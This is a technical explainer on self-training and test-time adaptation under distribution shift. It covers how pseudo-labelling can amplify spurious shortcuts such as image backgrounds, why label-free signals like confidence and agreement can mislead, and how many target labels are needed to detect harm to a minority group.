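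Liu and colleagues compared this remedy with ordinary weak-to-strong training in the two mismatched settings, one with imbalanced labelled data and balanced unlabelled data, and the other with the reverse. The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. In all three exceptions, the teacher was trained on imbalanced data and the teacher-student pair included the network MAE.

| Dataset | Mean relative gain, average accuracy | Mean relative gain, worst-group accuracy |
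|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | – |

These are relative gains, so an increase of 21.1% would raise a worst-group accuracy of 50% to about 61%. The Waterbirds figure is the average of 32.2% for teachers trained on imbalanced data and 10.1% for teachers trained on balanced data.

The remedy also beat the confidence loss on Waterbirds, but only slightly in the worst group. With teachers trained on imbalanced data, its relative gain was 3.4 points higher, which implies a gain of about 29% for the confidence loss alone. Giving weight to the student's own predictions therefore corrected many of a biased teacher's mistakes in this experiment.

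The method needs no group labels for training, but someone has to choose the fraction of examples and the value of $q$. The researchers searched over several values of each. They could set aside a fifth of their balanced test data for validation, which an engineer without target labels could not do.

### Why confidence selection helps here

Confidence thresholds tend to discard conflicting examples, and earlier experiments showed that this can strengthen a shortcut. Liu and colleagues likewise found that, with a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and their pseudo-labels were nearly always right. Selecting these examples therefore brings the mix of groups in the unlabelled data closer to that in the teacher's training data, which is preferable under the theory.

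Discarding the conflicting examples may or may not do harm, depending on their labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs conflict with the background rule and the teacher labels 40% of those correctly. Its labels then match the bird in 200 of the conflicting photographs and the background in 300. The labels of aligned photographs, if correct, fit both features equally well, so discarding the conflicting photographs removes more evidence for the background than for the bird.

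If the teacher labelled 80% of the 500 conflicting images correctly, 400 labels would match the bird and 100 the background, so discarding the group would remove mostly useful evidence. By this simple count, discarding it helps only if the teacher labels fewer than half of the images correctly.

This explains the contrast with Dharmasiri and colleagues, who found that keeping only the easiest Waterbirds photographs greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. Those photographs had human labels, so the discarded exceptions were correctly labeled. Jones and colleagues found that a worst group's labels can become less accurate as confidence rises, but this matters less here because few examples from that group remain.

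But after the conflicting examples are discarded, either the bird or the background can predict the remaining labels, so which one the student uses depends on its pretrained features. If those features make backgrounds easier to use, the student would probably keep using them.

Liu and colleagues removed each part of the remedy in turn to measure its effect. With biased teachers, training on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.7 to 8.6 points, depending on the dataset. Replacing the generalised loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 1.5 to 2.4 points. With balanced teachers and imbalanced unlabelled data, the two parts mattered about equally.

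Burns and colleagues had less success with similar ideas on language tasks and chess. They kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the *teacher* was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the teacher's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. The generalised loss did not help either. Their experiments had no deliberate mismatch between groups, so selection had less to correct.

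### Language models trained on their own majority vote

A language model can also act as its own teacher. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers each unlabelled question several times, its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards answers that match it. Niu and colleagues describe such methods as using extra computation to produce a stronger training signal.

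Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to become the label, which improves the labels if that answer is right and worsens them if it is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of 15 samples will be right 78.7% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right 21.3% of the time.

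Agreement can therefore rise while accuracy falls. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and training continues until the model always gives the answer it initially favoured.

| Questions on which the model initially favours the right answer | Agreement before | Accuracy before | Agreement after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 52% | 100% | 60% |
| 40 | 60% | 48% | 100% | 40% |

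Agreement is the share of answers that match the one the model favours. It rises by the same amount in both rows, so it doesn't show whether training has helped. Agreement can rise without a shortcut, because the model becomes more consistent on each question separately.

A shortcut would link a model's errors across questions. If the model tended to choose the longest option in multiple-choice questions, its samples would often agree on that option because of its length. Training on the most common answer could then strengthen this tendency and spread it to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Drawing more samples would not expose the problem, since they all come from the same model.

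*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the success of this kind of training depends critically on how reliable the model's own labels are. Reliability varies between questions, partly because each vote uses a limited number of samples. The paper also adds a cache to reduce forgetting when a model adapts over a long period.

He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, measured how often agreement picks out right answers. Their method, Semi-CoT, samples $K$ worked solutions to each unlabelled question and groups them by final answer. If a share $p_c$ of the solutions reach answer $c$, the uncertainty score is

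$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The score is zero when all the solutions agree. If nine of ten solutions agree, it is 0.14. Semi-CoT keeps a question only if its score is below a threshold.

| Dataset | Kept answers that were right | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 100% | None, already at 100% |
| AQuA | 97.1% | Slight loss |
| SVAMP | 96.3% | 2 points higher |
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 1 point higher |

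All four datasets consist of mathematical word problems. Agreement usually indicated a correct answer, although about one in twelve of the kept answers on GSM8K was wrong. Accuracy changed only slightly and didn't follow label quality. It fell on AQuA even though 97% of the kept answers there were right. The paper suggests that some of the solutions were poor examples for the new questions. Semi-CoT showed the solutions to the model as examples and did not retrain it, so these results don't show whether repeated training would have reinforced the remaining errors.

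### Confident wrong answers about corrupted images

Agreement and confidence are less useful when the input is degraded. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. Adding heavy random noise to the pictures lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 50.8%.

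They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was only 0.684 on clean images and fell to 0.588 with noise. Noise turned a right answer into a wrong one on 168 questions, and the model preferred its new answer to the correct option by an average margin of 0.258. Training that made the model more confident would tend to entrench those answers.

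Multiple-choice questions raise a further problem for methods that minimise entropy. In a bird classifier, "waterbird" means the same thing for every photograph, so the model can accumulate evidence about the class from one photograph to the next. But the letter A stands for a different statement in each question, so becoming more confident in A on one question doesn't help the model judge A on the next.

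Piórczyński and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of corruption, and they measured its confidence without retraining it on its own answers. In their experiment, confidence was a weak signal for selecting answers. The experiment doesn't demonstrate a shortcut, because random noise hides details of the image without breaking a correlation between a particular feature and the answer.

### Filtering answers with a separate verifier

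A separate model can judge the answers instead. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, trained a *verifier* to decide whether a worked solution is correct, on the assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one:

1. The generator, a small language model, solves 200 mathematical problems with known answers.
2. The verifier learns from these solutions, which count as correct if the final answer is right.
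3. The generator solves 100,000 problems without known answers.
4. The verifier judges the new solutions, and the method keeps those that it calls correct with low entropy.
5. The generator trains on the kept solutions and the 200 labelled problems.

The filter was strict, keeping only 2,911 of the 100,000 solutions.

| Training data for the generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
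| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 filtered solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The filtered solutions were almost as useful as 2,800 additional human labels. But the test set had only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers used another 500 problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, so the method needed more than 200 labels.

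The verifier and generator are separate networks, but both started from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so the verifier may make some of the same mistakes as the generator. The verifier can also learn its own shortcut. If short solutions were more often right among the 200 labelled problems, it might learn to score short solutions higher, and the filter would then bias the generator toward them. The labelled, unlabelled and test problems all came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the verifier would perform after a distribution shift.

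## Detecting amplification without target labels

Researchers often use labelled examples to choose the method, the confidence threshold and the number of rounds. Kato and colleagues, for example, used them to decide when to stop training. An engineer who has only unlabelled target data needs another way to tell whether self-training is helping.

### Signals that improve as the shortcut grows

Several quantities can be measured in any run without target labels: the loss on the pseudo-labels, average confidence, coverage, and the share of pseudo-labels that stay the same from one round to the next. The table shows them over two rounds of the two-feature example. The teacher has the strong shortcut, $z = x_1 + 2x_2$, and each student is fitted by least squares to all of its predecessor's pseudo-labels. Confidence is the distance from the decision boundary, with the weights rescaled to length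 1. Coverage uses the teacher's earlier threshold of 2 in every round.

| | Teacher | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on pseudo-labels | – | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Average confidence | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 50.1% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Pseudo-labels unchanged since last round | – | 94% | 98% |
| Target accuracy | 57.9% | 52.0% | 50.4% |
| Accuracy in conflicting group | 15.9% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

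All four signals improve while accuracy falls. As a model comes to rely on one of the two features, whichever it is, the features cancel each other less in the group where they conflict, so fewer examples lie near the decision boundary.

Accuracy can be just as hard to judge from entropy in real runs. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, DeYO's accuracy varied widely between runs that ended with nearly the same entropy.

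Comparing a model with an earlier version can be more informative. After 50 rounds of Tent on corrupted images, Lee and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model's current confidence scored 0.583, and the change in confidence since the start scored 0.894. But this signal, like their selection rule, fails when most pseudo-labels follow a shortcut.

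In the two-feature example, if 5% of the source examples conflict, accuracy on held-out source data falls from 95.7% to 94.9% and then 94.2% as self-training amplifies the shortcut. But a drop of 1.5 points is easy to dismiss, and on Camelyon17, source accuracy rose slightly under Pseudo-Label while target accuracy fell by 14 points.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose now that every source example is aligned, so both features always match the label. The labelled source data are then the same whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ is the core feature. The unlabelled target data are also the same in both cases, because the two features are equally noisy, evenly split and unrelated to each other.

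Self-training from the same teacher produces the same students in both worlds, and the same values for every signal in the first four rows of the table. Target accuracy falls from 57.9% to 50.4% in the first world but rises from 92.0% to 98.7% in the second. Any estimate of the second student's accuracy has to be the same in both worlds, so it must be wrong by at least 24 points in one of them, even with more unlabelled data.

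Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that target accuracy is identifiable only under assumptions that determine the target label probabilities from the source data and the unlabelled target inputs.

An engineer may not need to know the accuracy, only whether adapting the model is better than leaving it alone. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that this can be impossible too. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data and these error rates:

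| | Keep the original model | Adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| World B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

If the worlds are equally likely, any rule based on the unlabelled data picks the worse option at least half the time, with an average loss of at least 15.6 percentage points. A reliable choice is possible only when the same option is best in every world that could have produced the evidence.

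Outside knowledge can rule out one of the possibilities. An engineer who knows that the background is spurious and can edit the photographs can measure amplification without target labels, by checking how often swapping the background changes the model's prediction, both before and after self-training.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target data. It assumes the model is calibrated there, but a classifier that relies on the background usually isn't.

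*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced in the 2022 paper, needs a weaker assumption. It uses held-out source data to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of examples below it equals the error rate:

$$\Pr_{\text{source}}[c(x) < t] = \Pr_{\text{source}}[\hat{y} \ne y]$$

Here $c(x)$ is the confidence. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of the $n$ target examples $u_j$ that reach the threshold:

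$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(u_j) \ge t]$$

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates target accuracy using a confidence threshold $t$ chosen on labeled source examples. If a classifier mislabels 4% of the source examples, $t$ is set so that 4% of them fall below it. If 10% of the target examples fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The examples below $t$ need not be the mislabeled ones, but the estimate is accurate only if their number still matches the number of errors after the shift. Across a range of datasets and shifts, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

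The assumption fails in the two-feature example. With 5% conflicting examples in the source data and a new threshold for each model, ATC gives these estimates:

| | Teacher | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC estimate | 75.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| True target accuracy | 57.9% | 52.0% | 50.4% |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) detects part of the problem at first, because the teacher is unsure about many conflicting examples. As the shortcut grows, the students become confident about those examples and ATC no longer detects the problem, so an engineer who used it to decide when to stop would continue self-training.

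Agreement between models offers another estimate. Train two networks, $f$ and $f'$, on the same task with different random seeds, and use the share of target examples that they label alike:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(u_j) = f'(u_j)]$$

On average, the rate at which two training runs agree on labels equals their accuracy if the pool of possible runs is calibrated. This means that when 80% of runs would give certain examples a label, the label is right for 80% of those examples.

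Suppose half of all training runs on a bird dataset produce a perfect bird classifier and the other half produce a background classifier that is right on 50% of the target data. Average accuracy is 75%, and two random runs agree on an average of 75% of examples, so agreement estimates accuracy exactly. But if every run produces the background classifier, agreement is 100% and accuracy is 50%. Agreement can also far exceed accuracy when the runs aren't identical. In the two-feature example, two classifiers with spurious-to-core weight ratios of 2 and 4.5 agree on 94% of the target data, although both are less than 60% accurate.

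Jhawar and Wang list newer estimators designed for adapted models, including AETTA and TTALine. TTALine uses the relation between accuracy and agreement across models after adaptation. If all the models share a shortcut, their agreement would still be little evidence that the shortcut leads to the right label.

### Validation scores

Other scores rank candidate models without estimating their accuracy. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) puts each model's class probabilities for the target data in a matrix and selects the model with the largest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This score penalises collapse into one class. For 100 completely certain predictions in two classes, the norm is 14.1 if they split evenly, 12.6 if they split 90 to 10, and 10 if they all go to one class. Using this score to select models,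 the paper's method beat its best rival by an average of 12.4% on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs.

A bird classifier and a background classifier would both score 14.1 if each split the data evenly. The score relies on the same assumption as class-balance constraints, that correct predictions are confident and balanced across classes.

*Soft neighbourhood density* gives a high score when target examples have many close neighbours with similar predictions. But photographs can cluster by scene as tightly as by bird, so a classifier that relies on the background can also score highly. *Consistency* measures whether predictions stay the same after changes such as blur, noise and cropping, and the predictions of a classifier that relies on the background often do.

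### What happens when nobody uses target labels

Researchers in test-time adaptation long avoided the difficulty of choosing settings without target labels. They either tuned their methods on those labels or did not say how they chose the settings. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found it exceedingly difficult to choose the settings well. Each batch changes the model that processes the next one, so a learning rate that helps early can do harm later. The paper also found that the benefit of adaptation depends heavily on the starting model.

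*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods, using scores that need no labels to choose their settings. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs. The unadapted network scored 53.6% on this set.

| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 11.7% |
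| Soft neighbourhood density | 40.8% | 39.4% | 58.3% |
| Consistency | 59.6% | 58.6% | 48.8% |
| Source accuracy | 59.9% | 61.8% | 59.5% |
| 100 random target labels | 59.2% | 62.0% | 59.3% |
| All target labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% |

Choosing settings by entropy failed badly because all three methods minimise entropy, and the settings that minimise it most effectively make the model collapse. Lower entropy went with higher accuracy only up to a point. Cygert and colleagues recommend choosing with a score that the method does not optimise, but this also became unreliable in longer runs. For AdaContrast, a method based on contrastive learning, choosing settings by soft neighbourhood density worked as well as choosing them with target labels on the standard sequence of ImageNet-R images, but led to 7.4% accuracy on a sequence ten times as long.

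Source accuracy was the only score computed without target labels that clearly separated collapsed models from usable ones, though it often missed the best settings. These tests used image corruption, which leaves a shortcut about as informative about the label as before. Source accuracy would probably perform worse under a shift that breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

The candidates should also include the original model. On DomainNet-126, where the shift is between styles such as photographs and sketches, Tent reached 52.2% accuracy even with the best settings chosen using target labels, compared with 54.7% without adaptation.

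Results on medical images are similar. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate substantially under shift and noise, so methods tuned on them perform unevenly across medical centres.

Jhawar and Wang studied what information a selection rule needs. They tested five options, including no adaptation, on the same images in two orders, one random and one that grouped similar classes together. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 comparisons on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. A summary of the images that ignores their order cannot reflect these differences.

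On CIFAR-100-C, adding statistics on how the original model's predictions varied over time brought the selector to within an average of 0.31 percentage points of the best option, compared with 4.98 points for never adapting. The selector had learned from other corruptions for which the researchers knew the true error rates. When they randomised the streams, it no longer outperformed a rival that ignored order. Learned selection can therefore work when past shifts resemble the new one, but it also relies on labels from those past shifts.

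### How ACE selects models

ACE trains two heads to disagree on a chosen share of the target data, and its selection score reflects that purpose more directly. Daniels and colleagues compute the score on held-out data as the equally weighted sum of the loss on labelled source examples and the disagreement loss on unlabelled target examples. They keep the required amount of disagreement fixed while comparing models.

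The correct pair of heads can bring both the source loss and the disagreement loss to zero, as long as the required disagreement does not exceed the true mix rate. Two heads that share a shortcut would have a low source loss but a high disagreement loss. Across five datasets, the combined loss was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy for ACE. Source loss alone was misleading because models with a lower source loss tended to have a higher test error. For DivDis and D-BAT, the combined loss predicted test accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method.

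Daniels and colleagues also used the combined loss to estimate the mix rate itself. They ran ACE with many lower bounds and looked for the highest one that did not raise the validation loss much. Above the true mix rate, ACE has to force disagreement on examples where the correct heads agree, so the loss should increase. The signal was very strong on synthetic datasets and moderate on more realistic ones. However, they used the true mix rate and test accuracy to decide how much of an increase to tolerate, which they acknowledge was ad hoc.

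Even a low combined loss doesn't show which head to keep, or whether either head uses the core feature.

### Labelling a small target sample

In most of Cygert and colleagues' experiments, 100 random target labels were enough to choose settings within about one percentage point of the best. Detecting harm to one group can take more labels. Suppose an engineer wants to detect a drop in the conflicting group's accuracy from 65% to 54%, about the drop Tent caused on Waterbirds. A two-sided test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't changed. If it has 80% power, it detects a real drop of this size four times out of five.

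The most efficient design runs the old and new models on the same examples. If $\delta = 0.11$ is the fall in accuracy and $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, the required number is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Design | Conflicting examples needed |
|---|---|
| Both models on one sample; 11% go from right to wrong, none the other way | 69 |
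| Both models on one sample; 16% go from right to wrong, 5% the other way | 134 |
| New model only, if the old accuracy of 65% is already known | 152 |
| A separate sample for each model | 312 per model |

Only the examples on which the two models disagree need labels. When the models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the example doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the second row, the models would disagree on about 28 of the 134 examples.

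If nobody knows which examples conflict, the engineer has to sample from the whole target set. If a tenth of that set conflicts, a random sample would need about 1,340 examples to include 134 conflicting ones. An engineer who suspects that the model relies on the background could record the background along with the bird and test the conflicting examples separately.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the background can compare only average accuracy. If accuracy on the other groups stays the same, the average falls by 1.1 points, and detecting this takes about 1,360 examples. The models would disagree on only about 30 of them, so the engineer would still have few to label.

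But accuracy on the other groups seldom stays the same. If it rises by 1.2 points on the other nine tenths, the average does not change, and the harm cannot be detected from average accuracy however many labels are collected. On Waterbirds, Tent lowered the average by only 0.2 points. If it changed the predictions on 5% of the photographs, detecting that fall would take a sample of about 98,000, and about 4,900 of those would need labels. Looking at the photographs the models disagree on may be more useful than counting them, since a person might notice that most of the new mistakes show waterbirds on land.
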